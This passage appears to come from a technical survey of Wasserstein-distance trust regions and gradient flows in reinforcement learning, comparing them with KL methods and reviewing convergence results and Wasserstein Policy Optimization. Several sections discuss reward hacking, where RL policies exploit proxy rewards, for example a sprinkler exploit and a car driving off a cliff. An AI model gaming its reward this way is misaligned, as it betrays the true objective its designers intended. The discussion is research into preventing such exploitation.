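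| Change in one cell | KL (old ‖ new) | Wasserstein, costs 1 and 4 | Wasserstein, costs 10 and 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| swap the probabilities of left and right | 1.46 | 0.7 | 7 |
| swap the probabilities of left and picking up | 1.46 | 2.8 | 28 |

KL gives both changes the same size because they differ only in the names of the actions. Under the Wasserstein distance, turning round is a quarter the size of stopping to pick up. This suits a grid where the main correction is to turn round. But left and right take the player in opposite directions and are alike only in that both are moves. If the policy mostly needed to learn when to pick up, the same distances between actions would make that correction the largest.

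The last column shows why giving both versions a limit of 1 does not restrict them equally. With the original costs, an average limit of 1 never prevents the policy from turning round, because reversing direction with certainty in every cell has an average cost of exactly 1. Multiplying every cost by ten leaves the relative similarity of the actions unchanged, but the same limit then lets at most a tenth of the probability change direction, averaged over the cells. The example shows that a well-chosen cost can direct a large change to where it helps, but it can't show that Wasserstein updates lead to faster learning than KL updates of the same size, because the two sizes have no common unit.

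### Mixed units

The same difficulty arises within a single policy when its actions have several components. Suppose the policy sets the robot arm's elbow torque, in newton-metres, and its gripper opening, from 0 to 0.1 metres. An update raises the mean torque by 0.2 newton-metres and the mean opening by 0.01 metres, leaving both spreads unchanged. With ordinary squared distance, W2 is the square root of 0.2² + 0.01², or about 0.2. If an engineer records the opening in millimetres instead, W2 becomes the square root of 0.2² + 10², or about 10, although the arm behaves the same. With a W2 limit of 0.3, one update can move the mean opening from closed to fully open if it is measured in metres, but by at most 0.3 millimetres if it is measured in millimetres.

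KL does not have this problem. Let b = g(a) be the action in new coordinates, where g is smooth and invertible. The change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor:

p̃(b) = p(a) / |g′(a)| and q̃(b) = q(a) / |g′(a)|.

The factor cancels in the ratio p̃/q̃, so the average logarithm of the ratio stays the same. For several action components, the absolute determinant of the matrix of derivatives replaces |g′(a)|, and the same cancellation follows. In the example, if the spreads are 0.5 newton-metres and 0.02 metres, the KL divergence is 0.08 + 0.125 = 0.205 in either unit. The result also covers curved changes of scale, such as replacing a positive force by its logarithm. (Training as a whole can still depend on the coordinates, because a policy that is Gaussian in force is not Gaussian in its logarithm.)

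Because of this invariance, a KL limit cannot take account of the designer's knowledge that a newton-metre at the elbow matters more than a millimetre at the gripper. A ground cost can, for instance by giving each squared difference its own weight. Zhu and colleagues advise normalising mixed units before combining them, then choosing a cost that reflects the task and the directions in which changes matter most. For policy trust regions, however, they suggest starting with plain Euclidean distance, and warn that too tight a radius prevents improvement. They also report that there is no unified procedure for setting such radii.

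Dividing each component of the difference between two actions by the policy's current standard deviation in that component removes the dependence on units. However, for a shift of the mean, W2² then equals exactly twice the KL divergence, and a nearly deterministic policy can move only very slowly. Dividing by each motor's full range avoids this slowdown, though equal fractions of two motors' ranges may still have very unequal effects.

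### Small actions with large effects

Even a carefully weighted distance compares only actions, but an action's effect depends on the state. *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a car on a coastal road beside a cliff. A safe policy drives slowly, while the proxy reward favours arriving quickly and does not necessarily require staying on the road. A slightly higher chance of turning sharply towards the edge can then lead to disaster.

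Suppose the car travels at 20 metres per second, 1.5 metres from the cliff edge, and the action is its heading relative to the road. If a new policy points the car 2 degrees towards the cliff, the car drifts sideways at 0.7 metres per second and goes over after about two seconds. In the middle of a runway 60 metres wide, a car at the same speed could point 10 degrees off course and have more than eight seconds to correct it. A Wasserstein limit of 5 degrees would allow the 2-degree change that sends the car over the cliff but rule out the harmless 10-degree change on the runway.

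Rare actions cause a similar problem. Let the car make ten decisions a second and earn 1 for each decision on the road, but nothing after it has gone over. With γ = 0.99 and returns scaled so that a car which never swerves gets 1, a probability x of swerving over the edge at each decision gives a return of

0.01 / ( 1 − 0.99 · (1 − x) ).

Raising x from 0.0001 to 0.01 cuts the average time before a swerve from about 17 minutes to ten seconds and lowers the return from 0.99 to 0.50. Yet the KL divergence between the two policies on the road is only 0.0095, and W1 is only 0.2 degrees if a swerve is a 20-degree turn. Raising x from 0.1 to 1 changes the action distribution far more but lowers the return only from 0.09 to 0.01.

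These numbers come from reversing a two-state example by Laidlaw and colleagues, so that a rare action leads to permanent reward instead of permanent loss. They also proved that for any KL limit around a safe policy, however small, there is an environment where some policy within the limit loses almost all the possible return, while every optimal policy is arbitrarily far from the safe one. No single limit could then both exclude the harmful policy and allow an optimal one. The result about harmful policies also holds for Wasserstein distances, because moving a tiny amount of probability a fixed distance adds little to the total. The result about optimal policies does not carry over directly, since no policy can be arbitrarily far away when the actions have a bounded range.

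A designer could let the ground cost depend on the state and make it higher for steering near a cliff. The designer would need to know where the cliffs are, and could also put that knowledge into the reward. Song and colleagues' Cliff Walking experiments used a uniform cost, so a step over the edge had no higher cost than a step away from it.

### Measuring distance between behaviours

The alternative is to compare policies by their effects. Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. The true reward counts watered tomatoes, but the proxy also gives a high reward for standing at a sprinkler. The policy that exploits the sprinkler is closer to their safe policy than the best tomato-watering policy is, if distance is measured by KL between action distributions. The order reverses if distance is measured by the states and actions that the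 policies encounter, since the safe policy and the best one both spend most of their time watering.

A policy's *occupancy measure* is the discounted distribution of states and actions it encounters. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and returns are scaled to the same range, the returns of two policies differ by at most the sum of the absolute differences between their occupancy measures. This bound holds for every reward function in that range, including a true reward that nobody has written down. Limiting only the changes in action probabilities does not give as strong a guarantee.

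In *Learning to Score Behaviors for Guided Policy Optimization*, Pacchiano, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2019) compare policies more flexibly. A *behavioural embedding* converts each trajectory, the record of one whole attempt, into a description such as its final state, its list of actions or its total reward. Each policy then gives a distribution over descriptions, and the Wasserstein distance measures how far apart two such distributions are under a chosen cost C. KL is impractical here because many trajectories can share a description, so the description's probability is generally unknown.

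Their algorithm estimates the distance through its dual form, which seeks two scoring functions u and v that maximise

the average of u(x) over the new policy's descriptions − the average of v(y) over the other policy's descriptions,

subject to u(x) − v(y) ≤ C(x, y) for all x and y.

The maximum equals the lowest transport cost. The function u, called a behavioural test function, gives high scores to descriptions that are common under the new policy and rare under the other. In practice, the method adds entropy smoothing, which replaces the strict constraint with a penalty, and alternates between gradient steps on the test functions and on the policy.

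For example, we can describe each of the robot arm's attempts by where the cup ends up on the shelf, in centimetres. The old policy always leaves it at 0, and the new one leaves it at 1 or 3 with equal probability. With plain distance as the transport cost, u(x) = v(x) = x is optimal, and the Wasserstein distance is 2 − 0 = 2. Training adds β · u(x) to the return of each attempt. With β = −0.5, an attempt that ends at 3 loses 1.5 and one that ends at 1 loses 0.5, which pulls the policy back towards its old behaviour. A positive β would push the policy away from that behaviour.

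Behaviour-guided policy gradient (BGPG), a baseline in the earlier comparisons, uses a negative β and compares the new policy with the previous one. This gives a penalised form of TRPO with a behavioural distance in place of the KL divergence. Pacchiano and colleagues proved a bound for finitely many states, using visit counts for each state to describe behaviour and the sum of absolute differences between counts as the cost. If the distance is at most δ, the new policy's return is at least the surrogate objective minus δ times the largest absolute advantage.

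### Results with behavioural distances

BGPG outperformed TRPO on all six simulated control tasks in Pacchiano and colleagues' main comparison, with five random seeds each. But behaviour was described by the list of actions, so the distance reduced to an average over states of Wasserstein distances between action distributions. The experiment therefore tested a different measure of action change and did not test whether comparing consequences helps. Pacchiano and colleagues also list three penalty weights for the Wasserstein version but only one KL limit, 0.01, for TRPO, which may have favoured their method. When Song and colleagues ran the published BGPG code, it scored higher than TRPO on four of five robots. BGPG led by a wide margin on the four-legged Ant, 1,622 to 21, but TRPO was slightly ahead on Hopper.

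Pacchiano and colleagues used descriptions of outcomes in their tests of a companion method based on evolution strategies, which perturb a policy's parameters at random and move towards the perturbations that score well. In one test, they placed a barrier between an agent and its goal and penalised distance from the goal, so heading straight for it led to a dead end. With β positive, training rewarded behaviour unlike that of recent policies. Of the methods tested, only theirs reached the goal with both agents, a moving point and a four-legged robot. With β negative and an expert's trajectory as the target, the method also learned a swimming task much better than plain evolution strategies.

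The choice of description mattered a great deal. For the point agent, the final state and the reward remaining at each time step both worked, but a list of all the states visited did not, even though it contained more information. The four-legged robot needed the remaining-reward description to learn to walk.

### What a description leaves out

Two trajectories with the same description are at distance zero, however different they are. If the description of the robot arm's attempt is the final position of the cup, the arm can start slamming the cup down, or sweep a glass off the shelf on the way, without any penalty. When the proxy reward is higher for faster attempts, training favours these changes because they raise the reward without increasing the distance. A description built from the proxy reward has a worse gap, since an exploit that earns the same rewards at the same times as the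 intended behaviour has the same description.

Learning the embedding from data would spare designers from choosing the description by hand, and Pacchiano and colleagues left this for future work. But a learned embedding, like a learned reward model, can be wrong about trajectories unlike those in its training data. Zhu and colleagues warn that badly specified features distort the distance, and that performance may fall when the policy's behaviour shifts, even if the embedding stays fixed. Pacchiano and colleagues did not train on a proxy with a separate true reward, so their experiments do not measure how readily a policy exploits errors in the embedding.

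Comparing full occupancy measures removes the blind spots, but it may still not separate good changes from bad ones. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, compared three policies on four small grid tasks: a fixed starting policy, a good policy trained on the true reward, and one that exploited the proxy. They tested whether a penalty for occupancy distance from the starting policy could rank the good policy first at any weight. They tried two divergences and two ways of making the policies random on each task, for 16 combinations in total. In nine of these, no weight ranked the good policy first for any of the ten seeds.

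For example, suppose the starting policy has a proxy return of 10, the good policy has 12 at distance 2, and the exploiting policy has 30 at distance 4. After the penalty, the good policy scores higher than the starting policy only if the penalty weight is below 1, and higher than the exploiting policy only if the weight is above 9. For a weight to meet both conditions, the exploiting policy would have to be more than 20 away, over ten times as far as the good one. Opryshko and colleagues tested KL and χ² divergences, and a Wasserstein distance might rank the policies differently. A designer could choose a ground cost that places the exploiting policy far enough away, but would need to know in advance which states that policy would visit.

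## Policy improvement as a Wasserstein gradient flow

With squared distance between actions as the ground cost, a designer must still choose how far each update may go. As the steps shrink towards zero, the sequence of policies approaches a continuous path called a *Wasserstein gradient flow*. No algorithm follows this path exactly, but it is much easier to analyse than finite updates. Analysing it shows where transport updates lead, where they get stuck, and how their path differs from that of KL methods.

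### The JKO step

Take one state and treat its action values as known. A *JKO step* of size h goes from the old policy p to the policy q that maximises

average of Q(b) over q − W2(q, p)² / (2h).

The mathematicians Jordan, Kinderlehrer and Otto introduced steps of this form in 1998 to describe diffusion. An appendix to *JKO-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training robot controllers, identifies the step with the penalty form of a W2 trust region. This is the penalised transport update with β = 1/(2h), so a smaller h penalises movement more. Using Q in place of the advantage doesn't change the update, because the two differ by a constant in each state.

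Each action a moves to the b that maximises Q(b) − (b − a)²/(2h). At that b the derivative is zero, which gives

b = a + h · Q′(b).

Each step moves an action by h times the slope of Q at its destination. In the earlier torque example, where the advantage was −(b − 3)² plus a constant, β = 4 corresponds to h = 1/8, and one step moves every torque a fifth of the way to 3. Eight such steps, with Q unchanged, leave 16.8 per cent of the original distance to 3. Eighty steps with h a tenth as large leave 13.9 per cent. In the limit of infinitely many tiny steps, 13.5 per cent remains, and each action follows da/dt = Q′(a).

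### Every action climbs the slope of Q

In a task with many states, a change of policy in one state matters more if the policy visits that state often. The *functional derivative* of the expected return captures this. It gives the rate at which the return rises as probability moves to action a in state s, and it equals

d(s) · Q(s, a) / (1 − γ),

where d(s) is the share of discounted time that the policy spends in state s. Suppose a state takes up 2 per cent of that time and γ = 0.99. Moving a small probability x there from an action worth 10 to one worth 11.2 raises the return by about 0.02 · 100 · 1.2 · x, or 2.4x.

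Zhu, Gao and Li (2026), in *Global Convergence of Wasserstein Policy Gradient for Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, use this derivative to find the best direction of movement. Let v(s, a) be the velocity of the probability at action a. The return then rises at a rate of 1/(1 − γ) times the average of v · ∂Q/∂a, over the states and actions that the policy encounters. The transport cost depends on the average of v² over the same states and actions. For a given cost, the return rises fastest when v is proportional to ∂Q/∂a, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. So every action climbs the slope of Q, and it climbs faster where the slope is steeper. (When an action has several components, the slope is the gradient of Q with respect to all of them.)

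The visitation share d(s) cancels because it multiplies both the gain and the cost. If the cost counted all states equally, the best velocity would be proportional to d(s) times the slope, and the policy would hardly change in rarely visited states. With the usual weighting, a state that accounts for one visit in a thousand changes as fast as a common state with the same slope. The flow therefore protects rare states no more than a trust region that limits the average transport cost does.

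The *continuity equation* turns these velocities into a change of policy. For a single action variable and a policy with density p, it is

∂p/∂t = − ∂(p · v)/∂a, with v = ∂Q/∂a.

The product p · v is the amount of probability that passes action a per unit of time. If more probability enters a small interval of torques than leaves it, the density there rises. Probability can move from one torque to another only by passing through the torques in between. Q is the action value of the current policy, so its slopes also change as the policy changes.

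### Entropy and the Fokker–Planck equation

The flow described so far keeps concentrating the policy. Many algorithms counteract this with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability. Entropy is the average of −log p(a), and a temperature τ sets its weight. The functional derivative then contains Q − τ log p in place of Q, so the velocity becomes

v = ∂Q/∂a − τ · ∂(log p)/∂a.

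The second term pushes probability from crowded actions towards emptier ones. (Q now includes the entropy bonuses that the policy will collect later, and the literature calls it the soft action value.) Substituting this velocity into the continuity equation gives the *Fokker–Planck equation*:

∂p/∂t = − ∂(p · ∂Q/∂a)/∂a + τ · ∂²p/∂a².

The same equation describes particles that drift under a force while random collisions jostle them. An action behaves like one of these particles. Over a short time h, it moves by h times the gradient of Q, plus Gaussian noise with variance 2τh. *Wasserstein Proximal Policy Gradient* splits the penalised step into these two parts, first moving actions along the gradient and then adding noise, so it never has to calculate the policy's density.

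If Q stays fixed, the flow comes to rest when the velocity is zero everywhere. Then log p equals Q/τ plus a constant, so

p(a) is proportional to exp( Q(a) / τ ).

Under the flow's resting policy, g, an action whose value is τ higher than another's is e (about 2.7) times as likely. The average of Q plus τ times the entropy equals a constant minus τ · KL(p ‖ g), so the flow steadily reduces the policy's KL divergence from its target, g. The length of each step is measured in W2.

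### Moving probability and reweighting it

KL updates also have a continuous limit. With unchanged action values, k of the exponential updates described earlier multiply each probability by exp(kA/η) and rescale. With t = k/η, the result is

p(a, t) proportional to p(a, 0) · exp( t · Q(a) ).

This *reweighting flow*, known as a Fisher–Rao gradient flow, obeys ∂p/∂t = p · A, so each action's advantage is the relative growth rate of its probability. With an entropy bonus, it has the same stationary distribution as the transport flow, proportional to exp(Q/τ).

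A simple case shows how transport and reweighting differ. Let Q = −a²/2, with no entropy bonus, and start from a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The slope of Q is −a, so transport shrinks every action by the factor e⁻ᵗ, and the mean and standard deviation both become e⁻ᵗ. Reweighting multiplies the starting density by exp(tQ) and normalises the result, which gives a Gaussian with mean 1/(1 + t) and standard deviation 1/√(1 + t).

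| Time t | Transport: mean, spread | Reweighting: mean, spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.50, 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.25, 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.00005, 0.00005 | 0.09, 0.30 |

The two time scales are not comparable, although the transport flow looks much faster. Recording the same torques in tenths of a newton-metre makes every torque value ten times larger and the slope of Q ten times smaller, so the transport flow needs t = 300 to reach the policy it previously reached at t = 3. The change of units does not affect reweighting.

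A fair comparison must give both flows the same budget for changing the policy, and each flow does better under the budget it was built to use. At t = 3, reweighting has raised the average of Q from −1 to −0.16, and the new policy is at a W2 distance of 0.90 and a KL divergence (new ‖ old) of 0.60 from the starting policy. A transport flow that stops at the same W2 distance has mean and spread both 0.36 and a better average Q of −0.13. One that stops at the same KL divergence has mean and spread both 0.43 and a worse average Q of −0.18.

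### Local peaks

When Q has more than one peak, the flows can end in different places. Suppose Q has a peak of height 1 at torque 0, falls to 0 at torque 2 and rises to a peak of height 3 at torque 4. The starting policy is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so 97.7 per cent of its probability lies below torque 2.

Without entropy, the transport flow moves all of that probability to the lower peak, where it stays because the slope at the top is zero. Only the 2.3 per cent that started beyond the valley reaches the higher peak. The average of Q approaches 1.05, although an action with Q = 3 is available.

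Reweighting can shift probability from one peak to the other without moving it through the valley. The starting density at torque 4 is about 1/3,000 of the density at 0. Because the peak at 4 is higher by 2, this ratio grows by a factor of e²ᵗ. The two densities are equal at t = 4, and by t = 8 the density at 4 is about 3,000 times the density at 0.

This only works if the policy already has some probability on the far side. In practice the algorithm also has to sample torques near 4 to learn their value. Under the starting policy, about one sample in 4,400 falls between 3.5 and 4.5, so a batch of 1,000 usually contains none.

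With an entropy bonus, random noise eventually carries actions across the valley in the transport flow too. The typical crossing time grows roughly as exp(D/τ), where D is the drop from the lower peak to the valley floor and τ is the temperature. Here D = 1, so that factor is about 7 at τ = 0.5 and about 22,000 at τ = 0.1. A low temperature concentrates the final policy on the best actions, but can make the time to reach it impractically long.

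A JKO step of finite size can move a policy off a local peak even without entropy, because the step optimises over every possible destination for each action, however distant. Moving from torque 0 to 4 raises the reward by 2 and incurs a transport penalty of 16/(2h), so the move improves the objective whenever h is above 4. When h is very small, the penalty rules out such long moves. The flow therefore describes small transport updates well, but not an exact Wasserstein trust-region update with a large radius.

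### The first algorithms

The idea entered reinforcement learning through one-step problems, in which the task ends after a single action. In these problems Q is the reward, so it doesn't change as the policy improves. In *On Wasserstein Reinforcement Learning and the Fokker-Planck Equation*, Richemond and Maginnis (2017) took the small-step limit of JKO steps with an entropy bonus and obtained the Fokker–Planck equation and its stationary solution. They called the case without entropy degenerate, which is consistent with the collapse onto peaks described above.

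Their derivation is formal and leaves out the technical conditions that a full proof would need. They suggested noisy gradient ascent on the actions as an algorithm, although their formula for it has a minus sign where ascent needs a plus. They noted that a learning algorithm changes actions only indirectly, through the policy's parameters, so it would need a kind of parameter noise that produces evenly spread Gaussian noise in the actions. They warned that computing the W2 distance at every step takes a lot of computation and is numerically unstable.

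*Policy Optimization as Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) extended the approach to tasks with many steps and presented working algorithms. These algorithms approximate a distribution with a finite set of samples, called *particles*, and move them. In one version, each particle is a complete set of policy parameters, so the algorithm trains a group of policies together. In the other, the particles are actions, which a neural network generates from a state and random noise.

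In both versions, one force moves each particle using the gradients at nearby particles and pushes neighbouring particles apart. A second force stands in for the W2 penalty. Zhang and colleagues describe it as pulling a particle towards one from the previous step if their squared distance exceeds a threshold, and pushing it away if they are closer. A true W2 penalty only pulls a particle towards its origin. The algorithms therefore only loosely approximate JKO steps, so their results are weaker evidence about the flow itself.

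Zhang and colleagues tested the first version with 16 particles and a step size of 0.1 on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging a pole up, and controlling a double pendulum. Over five runs, it learned faster and reached higher average rewards than Stein variational policy gradient, a particle method without the Wasserstein term.

They tested an improved form of the second version on four simulated bodies and compared it with TRPO, DDPG (which trains a deterministic policy) and soft actor-critic (SAC). SAC also aims for a policy proportional to exp(Q/τ) but has no Wasserstein term. The table gives the highest average return and, in brackets, the number of episodes needed to reach a set score.

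| Task and set score | Zhang and colleagues | SAC | TRPO | DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer, 100 | 182 (76) | 181 (112) | 111 (433) | 50 (never) |
| Walker, 3,000 | 4,979 (2,289) | 4,255 (2,388) | 3,498 (3,020) | 2,138 (never) |
| Hopper, 2,000 | 3,249 (678) | 3,147 (736) | 2,604 (1,749) | 1,317 (never) |
| Humanoid, 2,000 | 3,078 (18,740) | 2,213 (26,476) | 5,411 (32,261) | 2,231 (34,652) |

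SAC is the most informative baseline because it is the most similar to the new method. The new method needed between 4 and 32 per cent fewer episodes than SAC, but the two methods' highest returns were almost the same on Swimmer and Hopper. The large savings over TRPO are weaker evidence about the distance measure, because TRPO discards old data after each update while the new method reuses it. TRPO also ended far ahead on Humanoid, the hardest task. The table does not report variation between runs.

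Zhang and colleagues also varied the weight of the Wasserstein term on Swimmer, with five runs per setting. A suitable weight made learning more stable and raised the final reward. This experiment tests the term more directly than the comparison with other algorithms, but only on one easy task.

Their proof of convergence has a larger gap. It treats exp(Q) as a fixed target, but in a task with many steps Q depends on what the policy will do later, so updating the policy also changes its target. A proof has to show that the policy converges even though its target changes. Zhu, Gao and Li point out that the guarantees therefore don't cover ordinary reinforcement learning.

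### Convergence when Q changes

Two papers from 2026 address the moving target. In *A Note on Convergence of Wasserstein Policy Optimization*, Šiška and Zhang (2026) argue that the flow converges linearly with an entropy term, so the gap to the best achievable return shrinks at least exponentially in time. Their objective penalises the policy by τ times its KL divergence from a fixed reference distribution, a version of the entropy bonus that stays well behaved when actions are unbounded.

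Their argument combines three facts about the policy p and its current target g, which is now proportional to the reference density times exp(Q/τ):

1. The velocity of the flow is τ times the slope of log(g/p). In each state, the value therefore rises at a rate of at least τ² times the average squared slope of log(p/g).
2. If g satisfies a *log-Sobolev inequality* with constant α, then KL(p ‖ g) is at most 1/(2α) times that average squared slope. So the flow cannot stall while the policy is still far from its target.
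3. The gap to the best return is at most τ/(1 − γ) times the average of KL(p ‖ g), over the states that the best policy visits.

A large gap in return therefore implies a large KL divergence, which implies steep slopes and fast improvement.

The exponential rate in the theorem is 2κατ, where κ is the smallest value, over all states, of the probability of starting in a state divided by the best policy's visitation share for that state. However, the paper's own inequalities give a rate of 2κατ(1 − γ), which is a hundred times slower at γ = 0.99.

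The constant α can be extremely small. Šiška and Zhang obtain it from a general criterion that multiplies the reference distribution's constant by a factor of about exp(−R/τ), where R is the range of the action values. If R is ten times the temperature τ, that factor is about 1/22,000. As with the wait at a valley, the theorem guarantees that the policy converges, but not within a practical time.

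Šiška and Zhang also assume, without proof, that the flow has a smooth solution whose density falls off quickly for large actions. They expect that refinements of earlier proofs could establish this. They also assume finitely many states, and κ is positive only if training can start in every state that the best policy visits.

Zhu, Gao and Li removed most of these restrictions. They proved that the flow exists and is unique, allowed general state spaces, and showed that the gap shrinks exponentially even in the worst state, with no condition on where training starts. They assume rewards are bounded apart from a quadratic penalty on large actions, which prevents a policy from gaining unlimited entropy by spreading over ever larger actions.

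They also analysed finite steps, in which each action moves up the current slope with added Gaussian noise. With a constant step size, the policy converges quickly to somewhere close to the best one but keeps an error proportional to the step size. For example, when Q = −a²/2, a step size of 0.1 leaves the variance about 5 per cent too large. With shrinking steps, the error vanishes, and the number of updates needed to reach a gap of ε is proportional to 1/ε.

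Near the best policy, the speed of convergence depends on how sharply that policy's action values curve. If they curve downwards everywhere with strength at least μ, the gap shrinks exponentially at the rate 2μ. In the example Q = −a²/2, μ = 1 and the policy's squared mean falls as e⁻²ᵗ, which matches this rate.

These theorems cover ideal flows and updates with exact gradients of Q, but not errors in the critic or the further approximation of fitting the flow to a neural network, as in *Wasserstein Policy Optimization* (Pfau, Davies and colleagues, 2025).

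Kerimkulov, Leahy and colleagues (2023) had already proved a comparable guarantee for reweighting. *A Fisher-Rao gradient flow for entropy-regularised Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* shows that the reweighting flow exists and converges exponentially to the best policy for the entropy-regularised objective. When both theorems apply to the same reward, temperature and reference distribution, both flows approach the same policy, and the distance measure affects only their path and speed. If the reward is a proxy, that policy is the best one for the proxy.

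### The curvature of the return

Dus (2026), in *Wasserstein Formulation of Reinforcement Learning*, studies how the slope itself changes along a path of policies. He minimises a long-run average cost instead of maximising a discounted return, and weights each state by how often the policy visits it in the long run. The gradient is again the slope of Q with respect to the action.

The second derivative has three parts. The first is the curvature of Q at the current actions, which is the only part in a one-step problem. The second arises because a new policy changes the value of later states, and so changes Q. The third arises because a new policy visits different states, which changes the weights in the distance measure.

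The last two parts make it hard to rule out local optima. Dus does so in one special case, where actions have no effect on the next state and the immediate cost is convex in the action. The cost is then convex along shortest paths between policies, so any local optimum is global. These conditions exclude almost every task for which reinforcement learning is useful.

A robot that has to pass an obstacle shows why. The immediate cost of steering slightly left or right may be smooth and convex, and passing on either side may work equally well. But some policies between "pass on the left" and "pass on the right" drive straight into the obstacle. The return therefore has two separate peaks, even though at most one action minimises the immediate cost of each steering decision.

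Dus demonstrates the calculations on a one-dimensional control problem, an inverted pendulum and a chain of five coupled oscillators. For small problems, he places particles at each point of a grid of states and moves them down the slope of Q. For the oscillators, he trains a deterministic neural network through a differentiable simulation. He presents these experiments as proofs of concept and does not claim to outperform standard algorithms.

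## Wasserstein Policy Optimization for continuous control

A neural network usually cannot follow the Wasserstein gradient flow exactly. The flow gives every action its own velocity, so it can turn a Gaussian into a lopsided or two-peaked distribution, while a typical policy network outputs only a mean and a spread. Wasserstein Policy Optimization (WPO) finds the parameter change that best approximates the flow. David Pfau and colleagues at Google DeepMind derived this update in *Wasserstein Policy Optimization* and built an algorithm from it for tasks with continuous actions, such as controlling robot joints or magnet coils.

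### Projecting the flow onto a network

At a given state, the policy's actions have density p(a), and the policy network has parameters θ. Over a short time dt, the flow changes the density by ∂p/∂t · dt, where the continuity equation gives ∂p/∂t = − ∂( p · ∂Q/∂a )/∂a.

A small parameter change Δθ changes the density p by ∇p · Δθ, where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters. To compare this with the flow's change, Pfau and colleagues add the flow's change to p, subtract ∇p · Δθ, and measure the KL divergence between p and the result. If the parameters could reproduce the flow exactly, the two changes would cancel and the divergence would be zero.

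For a small change u in the density, KL(p ‖ p + u) is approximately half the average of (u/p)² over p. Dividing a change in p by p gives the change in log p, so the task is to minimise

the average over p of ( ∂(log p)/∂t · dt − ∇log p · Δθ )².

This is an ordinary least-squares regression. The flow assigns each action a rate of relative growth, and the regression finds the combination of parameter changes that best predicts those rates. Its solution is

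Δθ = F⁻¹ · G · dt,

where F is the average of ∇log p · (∇log p)ᵀ, and G is the average of ∇log p · ∂(log p)/∂t. F is the *Fisher information matrix*, the same matrix that appears in TRPO's quadratic approximation of its KL limit.

Inserting the flow into G gives

G = − ∫ ∇log p · ∂( p · ∂Q/∂a )/∂a da.

In this form, G requires the second derivative of Q. Integration by parts removes it by shifting the outer derivative onto ∇log p, which also reverses the sign. The boundary terms vanish if ∇p times the slope of Q goes to zero at the ends of the action range, as it does for a Gaussian policy and any reasonably tame Q. What remains is an average over the policy's own actions, and with it the WPO update:

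Δθ = F⁻¹ · average over p of [ ∂(∇log p)/∂a · ∂Q/∂a ],

multiplied by a learning rate. When an action has several components, the product in brackets becomes a sum over them.

The factor ∂Q/∂a gives the direction in which the sampled action should move to increase Q, and how quickly Q would rise. The mixed derivative ∂(∇log p)/∂a describes how each parameter shifts probability near that action. If it is positive, raising the parameter makes actions just above a more likely relative to those just below. When Q also increases with the action at a, the product of the two derivatives is positive, which pushes the parameter up. F⁻¹ then converts these products into parameter changes, with smaller changes for parameters to which the policy is very sensitive. It also makes the result independent of how the network describes the policy, so a network that outputs the logarithm of the spread would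 make the same policy change as one that outputs the spread itself.

The derivation uses W2 to determine the direction of the flow and KL to measure which parameter change best matches it.

### The update for a Gaussian policy

For a Gaussian with mean μ and spread σ, all the factors have simple formulas.

| Parameter | Mixed derivative | Entry of F | Resulting update |
|---|---|---|---|
| mean μ | 1/σ² | 1/σ² | average of Q′(a) |
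| spread σ | 2(a − μ)/σ³ | 2/σ² | average of Q′(a) · (a − μ)/σ |

The mean moves by the average slope at the sampled actions. The spread grows if the slopes tend to point away from the mean, and shrinks if they point back towards it.

In the earlier example, Q = −a²/2 and the policy has mean 1 and spread 1. A sampled action of 2 has slope −2 and contributes −2 to both updates. A sampled action of −1 has slope 1 and contributes +1 to the mean update, but −2 to the spread update because it lies two spreads below the mean. Both updates average −1 over the policy, so with a learning rate of 0.1, the mean and the spread both fall to 0.9. This agrees with the exact flow, which keeps the policy Gaussian here. If Q is +a²/2, both updates equal +1, and the policy widens as it moves away from the minimum at zero.

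Integrating by parts again turns the update for the spread into σ times the average of Q″(a). The spread shrinks whenever Q curves downwards on average over the policy's actions, at a percentage rate that depends only on that average curvature. A policy at a smooth peak of Q narrows exponentially, however narrow it already is.

### Relation to older policy gradients

Other algorithms had used the slope of Q long before WPO. The *deterministic policy gradient* applies to a policy that picks a single action μ(s) in each state. By the chain rule, its update is

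average over states of Q′(μ) · ∇μ,

where Q′(μ) is the slope of Q at the chosen action. Pfau and colleagues trace the idea to the 1970s. WPO's update for a Gaussian mean has the same form, except that it averages the slope over sampled actions.

The averaging can change the direction of the update. Adding a small ripple to the earlier example gives Q = −a²/2 + 0.1 · sin(20a). At a = 0.94 the ripple makes the slope +1.06, so a deterministic policy there would move away from the main peak near zero. A Gaussian policy with mean 0.94 and spread 0.5 covers several ripples, whose slopes cancel, so its average slope is −0.94. A deterministic policy also doesn't explore by itself, so algorithms such as DDPG have to add noise to its actions, while WPO can learn the spread of its policy.

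WPO is also related to the *reparameterised* gradient, which SAC and an earlier method, SVG(0), use. These methods express an action as a = μ + σz, where z is standard Gaussian noise, and differentiate Q through this formula. Each sample then contributes Q′(a) to the mean and Q′(a) · z to the spread. Since z = (a − μ)/σ, these contributions are the same as WPO's.

The ordinary policy gradient averages Q(a) · ∇log p(a), which raises the probability of actions in proportion to their value without using the slope of Q. Pfau and colleagues show that, for a Gaussian policy, this average still equals the average WPO update. The two match because W2 between Gaussians is the straight-line distance in mean and standard deviation σ, so the steepest direction under W2 is the plain gradient in those parameters. Steepest ascent under KL follows a different direction. It multiplies the mean's update by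 σ² and the standard deviation's by σ²/2, so it slows down as the policy narrows.

WPO and the ordinary policy gradient can have the same average update but very different amounts of sampling noise. Suppose an action has n components with equal spreads, and Q is three times their sum. The slope is 3 everywhere, so every sampled action gives WPO the same update of 3 for each component of the mean. The ordinary policy gradient also averages 3, but its single-sample estimates have a standard deviation of 3√(n + 1), even after subtracting the policy's average value. This is 4.2 for one component, 14 for 21 and 31 for 105. The noise grows with n because the estimate for each component uses the value of the whole action, which also varies with the random choices in all the other components. Real action values are curved and the critic's slopes contain errors, so the true advantage will be smaller,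 but the calculation gives a reason to expect slope-based updates to do well with many action dimensions.

### Policies that are not Gaussian

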